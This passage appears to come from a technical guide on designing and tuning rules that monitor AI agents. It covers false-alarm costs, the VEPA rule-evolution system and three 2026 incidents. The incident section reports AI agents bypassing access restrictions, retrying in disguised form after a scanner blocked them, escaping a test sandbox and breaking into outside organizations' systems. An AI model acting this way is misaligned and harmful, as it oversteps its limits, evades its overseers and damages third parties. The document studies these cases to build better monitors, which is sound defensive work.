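Whether a rule should block depends on how many mistakes it makes and what they cost. The first rule in the table raises 11 false alarms for each true one, and the second raises 418. If a wrongly refused refund costs the shop $5 in staff time and goodwill, blocking with the first rule saves money when each harmful run it stops would have cost more than about $55. For the second rule, the break-even figure is about $2,100, and blocking with it would interrupt nearly a third of all honest work.

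Rule I does much better because it fires on an honest refund only when a record is wrong. If that happens once in 100,000 harmless runs and the rule catches 90 of 100 overpayments, about 99% of its alarms are right, which is accurate enough for it to block refunds.

Another reason S can block refunds is that an honest customer it stops needs only a minute to log in. Many of the refunds it stops would have gone to the right person, so S may do badly if an alarm counts as right only when it catches a thief. T's mistakes cause more trouble, so T only holds the refund.

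General rules like those in the second row should only sort cases for people to review, as Kekatos and colleagues suggest. Even then, they help little if harm is this rare. On average, a reviewer would find 0.1 harmful runs in 100 chosen at random, 0.24 in 100 flagged by the general rules, and eight in 100 flagged by the first rule.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the system useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting times. Waiting can help if more evidence arrives. A second alarm that was independent of the first would raise the chance of harm from 8% to 89%. Two alarms about the same odd but honest order aren't independent, though. Waiting also makes sense only for actions the shop can still reverse.

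### Changing the rules without losing what works

Shops change their policies, and a new rule can contradict an old one or undo decisions that were correct. *VEPA*, by researchers at Google and the University of North Carolina, describes a system that lets a language model rewrite the rules but leaves the decision to adopt them to an ordinary program. It works in rounds:

1. A language model turns each action into a record with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. The possible values come from a fixed list, such as "public" and "confidential".
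2. The active rules allow or refuse the action. One rule might refuse to send confidential data to an outside recipient.
3. The system then learns the correct verdict for some of the actions and sorts these cases into failures and correct decisions.
4. A second language model proposes changes. It can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules, and it produces up to 30 candidate policies per round.
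5. The checking program rejects any candidate with invalid or contradictory rules and scores the rest on the sorted cases.
6. New rules stay inactive until enough cases support them.

#### Contradictory rules

A condition in VEPA can only require that a field's value is, or isn't, on a list. Two rules can therefore apply to the same case exactly when every field has a value that both rules accept. The program compares each rule that allows with each rule that refuses, and rejects the policy if any pair overlaps. This check covers every case the fields can express, including ones that have never occurred.

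In the shop example, the rules "allow refunds to gold customers" and "refuse refunds to gift cards" would conflict over a gold customer's refund to a gift card. The program sends both rules back to the language model, which could narrow the first to refunds to the original payment card.

#### Earlier correct decisions

VEPA runs each candidate policy on the stored cases that the old policy decided correctly. It scores each candidate separately on repairing failures and on preserving correct decisions, then picks the candidate whose lower score is highest. A policy that scores 0.9 on repair and 0.7 on preservation loses to one that scores 0.8 and 0.85. Because VEPA trades preservation against repair, a new rule can still overturn some correct decisions.

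The last safeguard is the evidence each rule needs before it takes effect. VEPA estimates a rule's error rate from the cases it covers and activates the rule when the median of that estimate is at most 5%. With *s* supporting cases and no contradictions, the median is

1 − 0.5^(1/(*s* + 1)),

which first drops below 5% at 13 cases. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32 supporting cases, and two raise it to about 51. If contradictions come later, the rule becomes inactive again.

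This standard is lenient because a median leaves up to a 50% chance that the true error rate is above 5%. Requiring 95% confidence would take 58 supporting cases. The count can also include the cases the language model used to write the rule. The paper acknowledges that this makes the evidence look better than it is, and suggests counting only later cases as a stricter alternative.

#### Results

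The tests used 3,293 recorded cases from three benchmarks of agent safety and security. The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Here it is averaged over "allow" and "refuse", and a perfect score is 1. These are the results after ten rounds on a mixture of all three benchmarks, with correct verdicts supplied for half the cases.

| Method | F1 | Earlier correct decisions overturned |
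|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA (a language model with written safety lessons) | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER (rules learned without a language model) | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| AGrail (a language model with a growing checklist) | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding tree (rules learned without a language model) | 0.76 | 6.6% |

VEPA kept its lead under harder conditions. When 10% of the supplied verdicts were wrong, it scored 0.81 and the best language-model alternative scored 0.77. With correct verdicts for only 5% of cases, VEPA scored 0.79 against 0.74 for the best alternative, and 0.85 against 0.81 after 30 rounds. Removing the check for invalid and contradictory rules lowered F1 by 0.13, by far the largest drop from removing any part. Removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03.

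The F1 scores in the table cover only cases where VEPA's active rules applied, which may favor VEPA. On the separate benchmarks, those rules eventually covered 80% to 89% of new cases. A version that sent the remaining cases to a language model also beat the alternatives.

About half of the test cases were unsafe, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a system would perform where harm is rare. If a system judged 86% of safe runs and 86% of unsafe runs correctly, and 1 run in 1,000 were unsafe, only about 0.6% of its refusals would be right.

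VEPA couldn't handle the shop's rules as written. Its conditions can't compare amounts, add up refunds or refer to earlier steps, and the language model that fills in the fields can make mistakes or be misled by planted text. Waiting for 13 supporting cases would also be absurd for rule I, because each case would be an overpayment and the rule already follows from the shop's policy.

The archive of decided cases is easier to adopt. The shop can store every case a person has reviewed, along with the correct verdict, and run any new version of the rules on all of them. If the manager extends I to allow gift cards, only gift-card refunds should get a new verdict. A person should approve each changed verdict, and a hard rule shouldn't go live if it newly permits a case somebody has confirmed as harmful.

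### Signs that a rule has aged

A rule can also go out of date while nobody touches it, because the agent, the tools and the business change around it.

| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule never fires | Nobody breaks it, or it no longer covers the right tool | Plant a violation |
| People always override it | The limit is out of date, or the approver has stopped reading | Review a sample of approvals |
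| It often ends without a verdict | Somebody renamed a field in the records | Compare the start date with recent changes |
| It fires far more after a model upgrade | The new model takes different steps | Repeat the replay and the limited trial |
| Its list of exceptions keeps growing | The condition no longer matches the policy | Rewrite the condition |

The first two signs need some arithmetic before anyone acts on them. If sales haven't changed, the chance that T doesn't fire for 180 days is about 1%, so a gap that long is a good reason to test it. I may go years without firing simply because the agent reads prices correctly, and only a test with a planted overpayment can distinguish that from a broken rule.

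Likewise, T would send the manager about nine honest refunds a year, and the manager would be right to approve all nine. If the manager approved fifty a month and refused none, that would suggest the limit is too low for the shop's current sales. The log should record which version of a rule produced each verdict, because otherwise the firing rates before and after a change can't be separated.

### Three incidents of 2026

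Three company reports from the summer of 2026 describe agents that took serious unauthorized actions during internal use or testing. The judgments below about which rules could have fired were made with hindsight. Nobody has run these rules on the actual traces, so how often they fire on benign actions is unknown.

#### A public post against instructions

The long-running model in OpenAI's July post had instructions to share its test results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent about an hour getting past restrictions on outside access and then posted its results on GitHub.

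An invariant that checked the recipient field against a list of permitted destinations could have fired when the agent posted. But OpenAI's restrictions were already meant to do that, so the check would have to run where the agent couldn't bypass it. A threshold rule that counted refused calls from their recorded outcomes could probably have fired sooner, during the hour of attempts.

In a second case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to get at other systems' private solutions, and the model tried again in a form the scanner didn't recognize. A sequence rule that forbids further attempts on the same resource after a refusal, until a person approves, could have caught the second attempt. But it would have worked only if the object field recorded what the call would reach, however the model had written the call.

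OpenAI's fix was a monitor that reviews the whole series of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. Unlike a written sequence rule, the monitor isn't limited to sequences that someone has listed. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often. OpenAI hasn't published the monitor's detection or false alarm rates.

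#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards in tests of their cybersecurity skills. These verdicts are based on the dates in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

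| Kind | Rule | When it could have fired | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | No test agent holds administrator rights | June 26, 15 days before the break-in began | Actor and state after |
| Threshold | A limit on each test's use of an internal software service | By July 4, when heavy use made the service fail | Tool and timestamp |
| Invariant | Agents connect only to listed destinations | July 8, at the first outside connection of the July tests | Recipient |
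| Sequence | No use of a credential before the task has supplied it | July 10 at the latest | Source |

A threshold on the effort spent on one task might also have helped. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorized message board. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they were allowed to work. But a limit would have ended some honest work on hard problems too.

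A monitoring tool raised an alarm in time, reporting unusual network activity on June 27. Responders traced it to the test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A second alert on July 5 led OpenAI to take the affected service offline and close the gaps it knew of, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until July 20. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several such signs. The account of the June alert comes from OpenAI's own report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside researchers who analyzed the incident, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at July 7 to 13.

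OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have reversed the decision of June 27. It is practical only if false alarms are rare, because staff would otherwise keep pausing harmless tests. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

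#### Tests that reached real organizations

Anthropic's six runs belong to three incidents, the earliest from April. Its models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, and they broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

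An invariant that agents connect only to addresses inside the test could have fired in all three incidents. It would check the recipient field of the network log and fire at the first outside connection. The field has to hold the actual address because in one incident the invented target shared its name with a real company's website, and a rule that compared names would have allowed the connection.

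Threshold and sequence rules could also have helped in particular cases. One model looked through roughly 9,000 targets, so a threshold on distinct recipients would have fired early. Another published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. A sequence rule that required a person's approval before anything became public could have fired at the upload by checking the action and approval fields.

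All of these rules can be applied without knowing whether the model believed it was in a simulation. But someone has to apply them while the test runs, and Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing transcripts in July. It says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The first of these could be done with little effort by taking the precaution that Toyoda and colleagues took before each run, which was to start the test only if a trial attempt to reach an outside address failed.

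OpenAI turned its own incidents into new tests and found that models which improved on them also behaved more safely in use. The refund shop can do the same by adding a short trace in which rule I blocks an $80 refund on a $60 order, and the agent then pays $60 to the card and issues $20 in store credit. Rule I should fire on the store credit.
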